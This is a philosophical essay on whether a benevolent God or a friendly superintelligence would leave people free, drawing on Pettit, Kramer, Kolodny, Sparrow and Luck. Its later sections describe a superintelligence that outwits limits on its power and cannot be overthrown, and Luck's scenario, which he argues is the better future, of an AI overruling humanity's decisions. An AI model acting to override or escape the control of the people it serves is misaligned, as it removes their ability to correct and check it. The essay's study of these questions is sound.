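# Human freedom under a benevolent God or superintelligence

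## The question and the terms it needs

Political philosophers and theologians have long asked whether people should accept the rule of someone far wiser and stronger than they are. Since at least 1970, computer scientists have worried about a version of this question in which the ruler is a machine. The question is harder when the ruler is good, because it is much less clear than under a cruel ruler whether people have a complaint, or what it would be about.

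Suppose a being understands medicine, money and other people far better than you do, and understands you better than you understand yourself. It wishes you well, and nobody can stop it. It offers to run your life by choosing your work, your town and perhaps your friends, and it would choose better than you. You would be healthier and probably happier. Or suppose it makes no offer, and you find out that it has had charge of your life for years but has mostly left you alone, because it had no objection to most of what you wanted. You might accept either arrangement. If you object, you need a reason, and some idea of what you may do about a power you cannot beat.

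### A master, God and a machine

The human version of the case is a slave with a kind master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes an owner who means well and leaves his slaves alone most of the time, although law and custom let him treat them more or less as he pleases and he could start whipping them on a whim. The owner need not be wiser than the people he owns, so the case shows what kindness and power amount to without superior wisdom. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that he hated slavery, "not its mere incidents". Slavery is also a human arrangement that people can abolish.

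None of that applies neatly to God, which here means an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator unless otherwise qualified. A perfectly good being's kindness cannot run out, as a master's can. God also made the people God rules, and they had no chance to decline that rule and have nowhere else to go. Many believers would also deny that they face a loss under God's rule. The ideal of autonomy hardly figures in medieval philosophy, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* notes that many medieval philosophers would have agreed that people who live by right reason and the will of God are governing themselves properly, which would make obedience to God a way of being free.

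The third version is a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Its best-known image comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. That forecast was wrong, but the article's account of how people might lose control has aged better, and it involves no malice. The researchers Darrach met expected economic planners to delegate more and more to computers because the economy had grown too complicated, and generals to do the same for speed. A machine in such a role might one day rank its own efficiency above its ethical instructions. By then, Minsky said, switching it off would be like cutting off the country's food supply.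 People would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Minsky meant this as a warning, but the lucky outcome is the one that matters here. Sparrow (2023) starts from that outcome in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He observes that much of the writing on the dangers of AI is about how to make sure that a superintelligence stays sympathetic to people and serves their interests, or at least takes account of them. Such a superintelligence is called a friendly AI, and Sparrow examines what people's position would be if the engineers succeeded in building one. The comparison to pets has also lasted outside philosophy. In November 2026, The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet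 Labradors". Superintelligence is the only one of the three powerful beings that its subjects would have built, so it is the only one they could decide against in advance.

### Five terms

People who argue about these cases often talk past each other because they use "control" for several different things.

*Interference* means actually blocking, forcing or manipulating someone's choice. A guard who locks the door, an employer who docks your pay for going out and a friend who lies to you about the weather all interfere with your choice to take a walk. These examples match three kinds of interference in Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024): removing an option, attaching a penalty that makes it a worse option, and misleading the person about it. Pettit argues that an offer you can turn down only adds to your options, but an offer you cannot refuse reduces your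 freedom just as a penalty would, however welcome it is. So it matters a good deal whether the being in the opening case would accept a refusal.

*Domination* is subjection to another's power to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not the other ever uses that power. A slave whose master has never raised a hand to him, but could at any time, is dominated without being interfered with. Interference without domination is also possible. In an example of Pettit's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she pleads and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Philosophers disagree about whether domination without interference takes away any freedom. Pettit holds that it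 does. He understands freedom as the absence of domination, which is called republican freedom (a term unrelated to the US party).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) treats injustice as part of the basic idea of domination. If domination is unjust by definition, we cannot say that God dominates people without also saying that God wrongs them. It is safer to use "domination" for a relation of power and to argue separately about whether that relation is wrong. Pettit's definition works this way, so a believer can say that God has such power over us and that this is no cause for complaint.

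*Autonomy* is directing one's life by one's own judgement and values. A woman who joins the family firm because she has thought it over and wants to is autonomous in that choice. Her brother, who joins because nobody ever let him imagine anything else, is not, even if no one would have stopped him from leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) makes roughly this distinction between freedom, which concerns whether you can act on your desires, and autonomy, which concerns whether those desires are your own. Most accounts require both competence (enough reason and self-control to govern oneself) and authenticity (desires that are one's own and not the product of manipulation). Immanuel Kant used the word more narrowly, to mean giving the moral law to oneself, and some arguments about obedience to God depend on his sense of it.

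*Paternalism* is interfering with people for their own good and against their judgement. A state acts paternalistically if it makes motorcyclists wear helmets purely for the riders' sake when the riders would rather not. A being that could interfere but never does may dominate people, but it is not paternalistic towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, a difference that matters a great deal when the paternalist is very wise. A weak paternalist corrects only people's choice of means. He will stop a man from jumping out of a window if the man wrongly believes he will float to the ground. A strong paternalist also corrects people's ends, and will make a rider wear a helmet even if the rider cares more about the wind in his hair than about safety.

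*Legitimate authority* is a right to direct others that gives them a duty to obey, as distinct from the power to make them comply. *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (Wolff, 1970) gives the standard example of a thief with a gun, who can make you hand over your wallet but has no right to it. Most people think a government that sends them a tax bill does have a right to the money. Wolff points out that people talk about cheating the taxman but not about cheating a thief.

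To obey, in Wolff's sense, is to do what someone says because that person said so. A passenger on a sinking ship may follow the captain's orders only because everyone else is following them and confusion would drown people. Wolff argues that this passenger is not obeying, since he would have followed another passenger's orders if everyone else had been following those instead. Someone who does as he is told because a good argument persuaded him is not obeying either. A doctor's diagnosis gives you a reason to believe something about your body, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) classes as theoretical authority. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour claims practical authority, a power to put drivers under a duty they did not have the day before. Beings much wiser than we are would plainly have a great deal of theoretical authority, but it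 would take a further argument to show that they also had practical authority.

### Political freedom and free will

All five terms concern dealings between one agent and another, or a person's control over his own life. Political freedom depends on who has power over me, but "freedom" can also mean free will, which concerns whether my choices are really mine, so that I can fairly take credit or blame for them. John Stuart Mill set free will aside in the opening sentence of *On Liberty*, where he said his subject was civil or social liberty and not "the so-called Liberty of the Will". Pettit also sets it aside in his 2024 chapter.

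Pettit's more personal essay, *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, goes back to a summer in France when he was nineteen and another student in the dormitory asked what freedom was. Pettit had been reading Jean-Paul Sartre and wondered whether he was free not to care about pain and to refuse the dentist's anaesthetic. He also wondered what it would take to be free in relation to his parents, his church and his country. The first question is about free will, and the second is about standing among other people. As a practical test of free will, he suggests that you broke a promise freely if your friend is entitled to resent it.

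A person can have either kind of freedom without the other. Slaves have little or no political freedom, but they deliberate and choose, and Wolff insists that someone who has submitted completely to another's will remains responsible for what he does. Conversely, a citizen of a well-run republic who has no master is politically free even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature, or God's will, fix everything that happens, including her every choice. Whether she would also have free will depends on whether compatibilists are right that people can act freely and responsibly even in a determined world.

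Most recent writers address either free will or political freedom but not both, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Theory of Freedom*, which discusses Pettit's attempt to join them in a book. In ordinary talk, people mix the two. When Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denied in November 2026 that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, the dispute was about who should govern, and nobody had raised determinism. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei complained that the phrase lumped AI running the world together with AI driving a car.

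The confusion does little harm when the master is human, because he commands his slaves but did not design them. But a God who created people and rules them may also have determined what they are like and what they will choose. Both kinds of freedom are then in doubt, for different reasons, and resolving one doubt may not resolve the other. The same applies to any beings who run our world as a computation, if the simulation hypothesis is true.

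### What to settle before answering

We can start by asking whether a kind master who never interferes with you leaves you free. If he does not, the next question is whether God or a friendly superintelligence would be a master in the same sense, since neither holds a slaveholder's legal title. If one of them would be, people under it lose some freedom. How much that matters depends on whether running your own life is valuable in itself, or only because people usually know their own business best, which they don't when such a being knows it better.

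The being may also claim a right to rule, for example because it is wiser than we are. God could also claim this right on the ground that God made us and we owe our maker obedience. Believers who accept that claim commonly add that God still leaves people free, but it is not easy to explain how an all-powerful being could do so.

The question of free will arises if the being has shaped your circumstances or character, because your choices, including the choice to submit, may then not be your own. If the whole world is determined or simulated, you might wonder why you should bother to act as a free agent at all. The question of resistance comes after these, because you need a complaint before you have anything to resist. Even with a good complaint, you still have to know when resisting is right and what form it may take against a power that cannot lose. For a whole society, the decision is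 the more practical one of whether to agree to a handover, the transfer of its main decisions from people to AI systems.

People ask this about AI now because some of its builders say they may lose control of it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments and others to restrain the whole field. Two months later, the heads of rival companies were arguing in public about a "handover" of society to AI, The Straits Times reported.

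## Does a kind master leave you free?

A slave whose master leaves him alone can spend most days much as he likes. On the most common modern view of liberty, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin did most to define, people are free insofar as nobody interferes with their choices, so this slave is free to that extent. Pettit has argued since the 1990s that this view gets slavery wrong. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced his own view to the Romans, who thought that having a boss was what made you unfree. Their standard example was a slave with a gentle, kindly master.

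### Pettit's argument

Pettit reaches his view by correcting two simpler ones. Thomas Hobbes held that a person is unfree only when something stops him from doing what he wants to do. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, an objection Pettit calls devastating. So your freedom has to depend on all your options, including those you don't want to take. Berlin compared these options to doors and thought you were free if every door stood open. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them when he pleases. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, you go where you like only because he lets you, so Pettit concludes that the doorkeeper is in charge.

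The prisoner adapts his wishes to his confinement, and a slave can adapt to his master in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a slave who comes to understand his master's psychology, stays on his good side and so suffers less and less interference. If freedom is non-interference, this slave is becoming freer. Most people would say that he has only become more comfortable, and that he would gain freedom if the law reduced his master's authority. The comparison with the prisoner gives Pettit a reason to reject freedom as non-interference that does not rest on our horror of slavery. If you cannot free yourself by changing what you want, it is odd to suppose that you can do it by pleasing the person who has power over you.

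The same reasoning applies to whole peoples. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that Britain's lightly governed American colonies were nevertheless in servitude, because Britain could use the same power to make them pay one penny or their last.

According to *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), Pettit's 1997 book held that one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. He has since refined all three conditions. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit adds that the powerful party must know it has this capacity, since people cannot use a power they don't know they have. The weaker party need not know. A woman who learns years later that someone could have interfered in her life at will was less free at the time than she thought. The choices that matter most are what Pettit calls the basic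 liberties, such as speaking your mind, choosing your friends, moving house and changing jobs. Someone who has power over your basic liberties dominates you as a person, not just in particular choices.

The word "arbitrary" has caused the most trouble. A master with regular habits is still a master, so it does not mean random. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Republicanism and Political Theory* summarises one version of the theory, in which interference is not arbitrary if it tracks people's "avowed interests". By itself, that test would excuse a ruler who interfered a great deal, as long as he served what people said they wanted. By the time of *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit had replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) explains that, under the later test, I control your power to interfere with me if you can use it only on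 terms that I impose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a change of wording for clarity, and Pettit says the word was only ever meant to describe unchecked power, however its holder uses it. But the later wording is clearly stricter about a benevolent ruler, who might follow my interests perfectly while I have no control over whether he does. If Bob withheld the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard out of concern for her health, but without her instructions, he would dominate her, however good his judgement was.

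Republicans disagree about who must control the powerful. Some, including Frank Lovett, think it is enough that effective, publicly known rules reliably bind them. Pettit thinks the people subject to power must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A ruler that could not break its own published rules might meet Lovett's standard but not Pettit's if its subjects had no control over it.

No citizen controls a government the way Andrea controls Bob, so Pettit settles for an equal share in controlling it. People choose those who govern them, and they can contest what the government does in the courts, in the press or in the streets. For this to work, officials have to give reasons that are open to public debate, and anyone who objects needs an impartial place to take the objection. Pettit proposes a test for whether the system protects each person as well as the people in general. If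 the government decides to build a prison next to your house, you should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck, and that the system would have made the same decision even if nobody in office had anything against you. A kind master may also hear complaints and give in to most of them, but if he can stop listening whenever he likes, his subjects still need his permission to be heard.

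Nobody has complete protection against everyone else, so Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to decide how much is enough. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from the other's power to interfere. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a slave fails it even if he stares his master down, and a timid citizen passes it even if he trembles before his equals. People can also pass the test despite considerable inequality. Pettit does not object in principle to some people travelling by private plane, provided that everyone is equally secure in the liberty to travel. The protection need not all come from the law, since the prospect of ostracism may be enough to stop a rich man from interfering.

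Even if a kind master takes away people's freedom, they may not be better off without him. Parents have a great deal of unchecked power over small children, yet few of us think children would be better off without parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a relationship can be good overall even if parts of it are not. Giving children legal rights against their parents improved childhood, which suggests that unchecked power was never what made the relationship valuable.

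### The gentle giant

*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) retells a case that the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer devised to show that power alone does not make anyone unfree. A giant is born in a village, so much cleverer and stronger than her neighbours that she could subjugate them all. She hates the idea and moves to some far-off hills so that she never has to meet them. The chance that she will ever restrain a villager is effectively zero. By Pettit's definition, she seems to dominate the whole village. Kramer doubts that she has made anyone there unfree, and concludes that the probable use of power is what reduces freedom.

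Kramer and Ian Carter, who holds a similar view, agree with Pettit that most kind masters reduce their slaves' freedom, but for a different reason. They measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations of things she can do, now and in the future, and weight the future ones by how likely it is that nobody will stop her. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either, but not both. Similarly, a slave may be able to answer back or to avoid a flogging, but not both, and this makes him less free even if he never wanted to answer back. A master who might turn cruel also makes future interference more likely. As Goldwater observes, Pettit thinks slavery makes people unfree by its nature, while Kramer and Carter think it is only likely to make them less free.

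Suppose a woman has 1,000 equally important and mutually compatible options, and there is a 0.1% chance that her master will block any given one. If we weight each option by its chance of staying open, she has 1,000 × 0.999 = 999, so the master reduces her freedom by a thousandth. This simple count ignores combinations of options, and their chances of staying open depend on whether the risks are independent. If the master decides on each option separately, the chance that he leaves all 1,000 open is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and a plan that needs 100 of them has about a 90% chance of surviving. If instead there is a 0.1% chance that he flies into a rage and blocks everything, all 1,000 stay open with a probability of 99.9%. She would therefore be freer under the master who blocks everything at once than under the one who decides separately if we counted combinations, although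 the simple count is 999 for both.

Her master can block any of the 1,000 options at will, so on Pettit's view she has 0 undominated options. She still has 0 if the risk falls to one in a billion, which raises the probability count to 999.999999. If she instead has no master, but faces the original 0.1% risk because a stranger might turn up, gain power over her and use it, the probability count is 999 again. But she then has 1,000 undominated options, because nobody has power over her yet.

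Pettit would not measure people's freedom by adding up options like this. He ties a person's freedom to her status, and he thinks domination comes in degrees that depend on such things as how difficult or dangerous it would be for the powerful party to interfere. But his own reply to the objection draws a contrast much like the one between the master and the stranger. It may be possible *for* someone to interfere with you, because he already has the power, or merely possible *that* someone will come to have it. In both cases you have reason to worry in proportion to the risk. In the first, you can also complain that another person has power over you, and that complaint stays the same however small the risk becomes. So Pettit does take the odds into account, but his reply doesn't show that the extra complaint is about freedom, and Kramer denies that it is.

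Kramer's story also leaves it unclear whether the giant *will not* interfere or *cannot*. If she merely thinks interference is wrong, Pettit has to say that she dominates the village, since people sometimes act against their convictions out of weakness or malice. But in a 2008 essay that Simpson cites, Pettit says that an inner obstacle can end domination if it disables the person, as a phobia does. If the giant's loathing were that strong, she would not dominate anyone.

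### Could the people be the master?

If power is enough for domination, many people besides the giant dominate us. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* mentions rogue police officers, muggers and dictators with nuclear bombs, who could interfere with us even in a society under the rule of law. Simpson argues from this that nobody can ever have republican freedom.

Pettit relies on the state to protect people from each other, and on the people to restrain the state, by revolution if necessary. Nobody can carry out a revolution alone, so the people must hold this power together. But a crowd that can bring down a government can also overpower any one person, and only its members' decency stops them. Pettit cannot count decency as protection, because then a slave with a kind enough master would be free. So the state dominates everyone if the people cannot restrain it,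 and the people dominate each other if they can.

Simpson illustrates this with three kind masters, any two of whom could together overpower a slave. The slave does as he likes, but only with their joint permission, and he would still be wise to keep on good terms with them. In a more realistic version, a Dalit man (from the group once called "untouchable") draws water from a well that the upper castes also use, in an Indian village that has sincerely given up the caste system. He no longer thinks about being attacked. But only the villagers' new convictions keep them from attacking him, so by Pettit's standard he is still at their mercy.

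Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a collection of people does not have a power merely because its members could use one if they organised. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Two of her neighbours would each like to attack her, and could do it together but not alone. Neither knows what the other wants, and asking would be risky, so they cannot attack her and do not dominate her. To have that power, they would need to know of each other's wishes and have some plan for acting on them. By contrast, white customers in a café in the early twentieth-century American South each knew that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the others would back him up. They therefore dominated the Black customer even if none of them told him to leave.

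On this account, citizens in a healthy democracy know that others will support them if they protest against an abusive government, but they have no such assurance if they persecute a neighbour. Pettit borrows a comparison from Lovett. Following the rules of the road lets drivers avoid collisions together, but it doesn't give them a way to attack cyclists together.

This works well against the fear that any random set of strangers dominates you, but less well for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave may have good reason to fear the masters and defer to them, because the masters could so easily reach an agreement, but deny that they dominate him until they do. The slave then has good reason to flatter people who do not, strictly, have power over him. This weakens one of the best arguments that a kind master takes away freedom, which was that the slave needs to flatter him.

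Simpson concludes that our freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue. He thinks that people with firm enough inner restraints do not threaten anyone's freedom, so if he is right, a ruler's goodness could in principle leave us free. But relying on the decency of a single ruler whom nobody could stop is different from relying on that of a whole population, in which some people will usually defend you if others turn on you.

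### Less freedom, or freedom worth less?

The probability view also has an awkward consequence, which Boccacci takes from an article by Michael Harbour. Suppose a slave has a kind master who seldom asks anything of her and gives her plenty of money and goods to use as she likes. She has no trade, so if he freed her she would be destitute, and other people would interfere with her constantly. Kramer and Carter have to say that she has more freedom as a slave.

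Boccacci thinks they should accept this and stop treating the harm as a loss in the amount of freedom. Masters often reduce how much freedom their slaves have, but even a master who doesn't will make that freedom worth less. Freedom of speech and religion help to make someone a free citizen, but they don't do this for a slave who has them by her master's permission. Freedom also usually helps people live by their own judgement, but a slave may adopt her master's religion out of awe or admiration, even if he would never have punished her for keeping her own. And it is hard to respect yourself as someone who runs your own life when you know that you do so by another's permission.

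Having a master also makes it harder to plan. In Boccacci's example, a slave can have lunch now and coffee later, for 5 + 15 = 20 units of satisfaction, or coffee now and lunch later, for 7 + 10 = 17. But her master may call her away before she has the second. Lunch first is better only if she has more than a 40% chance of being left alone later on. If she can't estimate that chance, she may easily choose wrongly. A slave who gets better at predicting her master recovers this part of the value of her freedom, but not the rest.

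The last, subtler loss is that the slave's refusals are less her own. Most of us would rather have ten options than two, even if our favourite is among the two. One explanation is that we make our own mark on the world by turning down the other nine. If a master who usually offers apples or pears adds oranges and strawberries today, the slave can refuse more, but only because he chose to let her.

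Boccacci claims that this explains why the slaveholder troubles us and the gentle giant does not, since the giant has none of these effects. That is mostly right, but his point about citizenship applies to the giant too. He says that being subject to arbitrary power in itself denies someone the status of a free citizen, and the villagers are subject to the giant's power even if she never comes down from the hills.

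Pettit could also use much of this to support his own account. He grants that both Berlin's account and his own describe freedom in the ordinary sense of the word, but he prefers his because it picks out something that matters more. If freedom loses so much of its worth under a master, that is some reason to reserve the word for freedom without a master.

### Is the wrong inferiority?

Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) argues that the slave's complaint is about rank rather than freedom. Kolodny holds that everyone has a claim not to stand beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and the slave stands beneath his master. Pettit's 2026 paper, written for a colloquium at New York University that September, replies to the book. It also answers Simpson, because Kolodny uses a version of Simpson's argument.

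Kolodny identifies the wrong as subordination. As Pettit reports the theory, you can be subordinate to someone because he has power over you, because he has more power than you over other people, or because he receives more regard than you for no good reason. In each case, the difference must affect how the two of you relate. It does if the superior uses his power or welcomes having it, for instance by accepting gifts meant to placate him. It also does if the inferior fears the power or is grateful that the superior doesn't use it. So a slave who thanks his master for never beating him is subordinate in the full sense. Differences of rank are less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when they are brief, limited to one part of life or easy to escape, or when the people are otherwise equals.

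Pettit thinks Kolodny's focus on inferiority makes too much depend on attitudes. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well disposed to Nora and perhaps regretting his power. Nora could solve it by treating him with indifference or defiance, which seems to make her partly to blame if she does not. Reforming the law would help but would not be necessary. Pettit thinks the law is the central problem, since Nora lives at Torvald's mercy until it changes, however he feels about it. Kolodny can reply that subjection to an "alien power" may also be objectionable in itself, though he thinks inferiority is the clearer and more serious complaint.

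The example of slavery cannot be used to decide between them. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that they are wrong for many reasons, each sufficient on its own. A better test would keep the master's power but remove the whipping, the selling and the contempt.

### A ruler who never interferes

Suppose a ruler has complete power over a people but never uses it, and only the ruler knows the power exists. Pettit's view implies that these people are unfree and mistaken about their condition. For Kramer and Carter, their freedom depends on how likely the ruler was to interfere. If there was never any real chance of interference, the people are as free as they would be with no ruler. If the ruler nearly interfered every year but decided against it each time, they had less freedom than their untroubled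 lives would suggest. Simpson would ask whether the ruler's restraint came from sufficiently firm virtue. On Boccacci's account, the people keep their self-respect, can plan as well as anyone, and have lost at most the status of free citizens. Kolodny would find no subordination, because nobody has noticed the power and the ruler has done nothing with it.

Suppose the secret comes out, and people start to thank the ruler for its patience, watch what they say, and teach their children not to annoy it. Pettit's verdict stays the same, since they have only discovered what was already true. Kramer and Carter's verdict changes only if the ruler has become more likely to use its power, or would punish people who stopped being polite. But people have now begun to lose self-respect and independent judgement, which is Boccacci's concern, and to feel the fear and gratitude that Kolodny counts as submission.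 Kolodny's remedy would be for people to stop submitting, which might be possible even if they could never take away the ruler's power.

Kolodny's complaint may not apply to every such ruler, however. He holds that only individual, natural persons can stand as superior and inferior in the relevant way, and he calls it a kind of category mistake to rank a person below a collective body such as a state. Pettit's definition has no such limit, because any agent can dominate others if it has the power and knows that it does. Sparrow uses Pettit's idea when he argues that a friendly AI would still be our master.

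## Would a friendly superintelligence or God be our master?

Sparrow argues that a being with unchecked power over people is their master, whatever its intentions. He considers legal ownership, which a slaveholder has but God or a superintelligence would not, irrelevant. He imagines engineers building an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, which then builds a slightly more intelligent one, and so on until machines are far more intelligent than people. He thinks people would have lost their freedom even if the resulting superintelligence were friendly.

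### What friendliness leaves out

Not everyone minds the prospect. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said that people would want to "be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes him as a contrast to Sparrow, whose reasoning he sets out in numbered steps. Reworded a little, they are:

1. Freedom is something we should want.
2. Anyone who should want freedom should want to have no dominator.
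3. Anyone who should want to have no dominator should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should hope that there is never a friendly superintelligence.

A friendly AI would have the power to interfere in our choices. But to dominate us, as Pettit defines domination, it must also be able to interfere at will, and its friendliness might seem to rule that out.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would be a dictator, though a benevolent one, even if it interfered only when this served our interests. He uses an early version of Pettit's theory, which holds that power is compatible with freedom only if something forces its holder to respect people's interests as they themselves see them. A friendly AI would respect those interests because it wanted to, not because anything forced it to, so on this theory we would not be free.

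A more promising idea is that the AI would consult us. People would act as the legislature and decide what they wanted, and the AI would act as the executive and find the most efficient way to get it. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit but is not enough. In a free society, he says, power is "hostage to reason". A government has to listen to reasons and justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens who remain unconvinced can stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that consulted us would be listening to reason, but nobody could overthrow it. People who worry about superintelligence assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, which is why they are so anxious for it to be friendly.

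The possibility of overthrow is a relevant test even though courts and elections are the main restraints on real governments. Courts and elections restrain a president only because soldiers, clerks and tax collectors will obey a judge or a new president instead. A superintelligence that ran its own machines would not need anyone's obedience, so courts and elections could not restrain it in this way.

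Some AI researchers want a guarantee that a friendly AI would stay friendly. It would have to start out wanting to serve people and never want to change that. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He argues that an AI that merely never wants to harm us still dominates us, because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would keep our freedom only if the AI could not act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

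He doubts that anyone could build this. People would have to impose limits on something much cleverer than they are, and he is not sure that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent. Making its motives unalterable might protect our freedom, but it would also make any mistakes in them permanent. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine built to make paperclips uses people as raw material. A machine that had a slightly wrong idea of human interests and couldn't revise it could go wrong in a similar way.

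Sparrow also expects people to pander to the AI, much as dogs try to please whoever feeds them, and to fail Pettit's eyeball test. He treats the test as a measure of whether people feel dominated, and assumes that such feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's own version, in which people fail if they have good reason for fear or deference, suits Sparrow's argument better, because the people he most needs to describe as unfree are like contented pets and might feel no fear at all.

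Sparrow's conclusion is more cautious than the fourth step in Luck's list. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. He insists only that they should see this prospect as a threat, not a promise, and that the benefits would have to be spectacular to make up for the loss of freedom. He therefore thinks people have a strong, but not necessarily decisive, reason not to build a superintelligence.

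### The same argument about God

Luck replaces the superintelligence in the argument with God. If we should not want anything to dominate us, and God would dominate us, then we should want God not to exist. This is a form of anti-theism, and many people who like Pettit's idea of freedom would be surprised to find themselves committed to it. Luck is challenging people who accept Sparrow's argument but would be glad if there were a God. They must either find a relevant difference between God and the AI or give up one of the premises.

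Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's God, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, rather than the God of any particular scripture. This is the more interesting case, because the God who plays a part in the death of Job's children would obviously have the power that Sparrow fears. Swinburne derives God's goodness from God's knowledge and freedom. An all-knowing being knows which action is best, and a being free of all irrational influences does what it knows to be best. The argument applies even to a God who made the universe and then left it alone, provided that God could intervene.

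Luck considers four possible differences between God and a friendly AI, which correspond to Sparrow's points about AI. The obvious one is God's goodness. God would know our interests better than we do and would never act from malice, but roughly the same is true of a friendly AI. Pettit also counts interference as domination if it follows someone else's judgment of your interests, even if that judgment is better than yours. God might consult people first, for example before sending a flood, but they still could not remove God from power if they disliked the decision. Some believers would say that God has already given people control by giving them free will. Luck replies that free will is necessary but not sufficient for the control Pettit has in mind. The eyeball test does not distinguish God from a friendly AI either, because God is further above us than any machine could be.

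Sparrow also suspected that a being unable to want certain things would not be a real agent. Luck points out that you probably cannot genuinely want to torture an innocent child for fun, yet you are an agent. God could not have any immoral or irrational desires, and theists do not usually deny that God is an agent. So a machine that could not want to be unfriendly might be an agent too. That seems right, and it removes one of Sparrow's doubts about building in friendliness, but not the other two.

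Some people will object to comparing AI with God. The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It* reports that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI warned that thinking of AI as God is a form of idolatry. It also reports that a founder of AGI House, a group home for software developers, thought the encyclical showed no understanding of AI and believed AI is becoming like God. Luck's argument does not need either of them to be right, because it compares the two beings' power over us, and people can recognize that a machine is more powerful than they are without worshipping it.

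However, people can decide whether to build a superintelligence, but not whether God exists. Luck does not test this difference, which matters more than the four he does test. A woman may be glad to live under God, or resigned to it, and still refuse to help make a second master for herself and for billions of people whom nobody has asked. Sparrow's paper is mainly about whether to build a superintelligence. Luck's parallel counts against the claim that domination is so bad that we should wish no dominator existed, but it counts less against the claim that we should not create one.

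### The aliens and the parents

Luck finds no difference that exempts God, so he gives up the premise that we should want to be free, at least if this means completely free. He asks us to compare two futures. In both, people build a friendly superintelligence and use it to create technologies that transform them. Despite the AI's efforts, the technologies make people extremely decadent. Corrupted by strange new desires and afraid of losing their endless luxury, they decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life everywhere. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it prevents the attack.

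The future in which the AI intervenes is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity. Luck concludes that we should want an AI that never acts against our interests for the wrong reasons, rather than one that never acts against them at all. We should want what he calls optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when it was right to. Such a dominator would let a parent scold a child slightly too harshly, because the parent's freedom to bring up the child is worth more than the small harm, but it would be right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

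The comparison shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from wiping out everyone else, but not that this somebody should answer to no one. Luck also says that if uncontrolled interference were the only way to stop terrorists or rogue nations from committing an atrocity, then arguably someone should dominate them. But a republic's police stop murderers under laws that the murderers, as citizens, have an equal share in controlling, and Pettit would call that interference without domination. He could also say that the aliens' freedom is at stake, since humanity dominates them if it can exterminate them at will. Republicans would then have their own reason to want a check on human power.

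People might set up the check by instructing the AI, while they were still decent, to block any attack on other civilisations and to ignore later pleas to let one through. This would be like Andrea giving Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard, except that twenty-four hours' notice would be far too short. Luck has a good reply to this. If the corrupted people could still cancel the instruction, they would, and if they couldn't, they would live under a power that their ancestors had set up and they could not control. A guardian strong enough to stop a technologically transformed humanity from going to war would probably also be strong enough to do anything else to humanity, whatever its instructions were. So a check that works against a whole corrupted species may be impossible without something close to domination. This still supports keeping the guardian's task as narrow as possible, and doesn't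 justify a general power over where people live and whom they marry.

We also know from the story that the people are corrupt and the AI is right. People living through it would see only that a machine had overruled them and called them corrupt, and a machine that was wrong about them might say the same.

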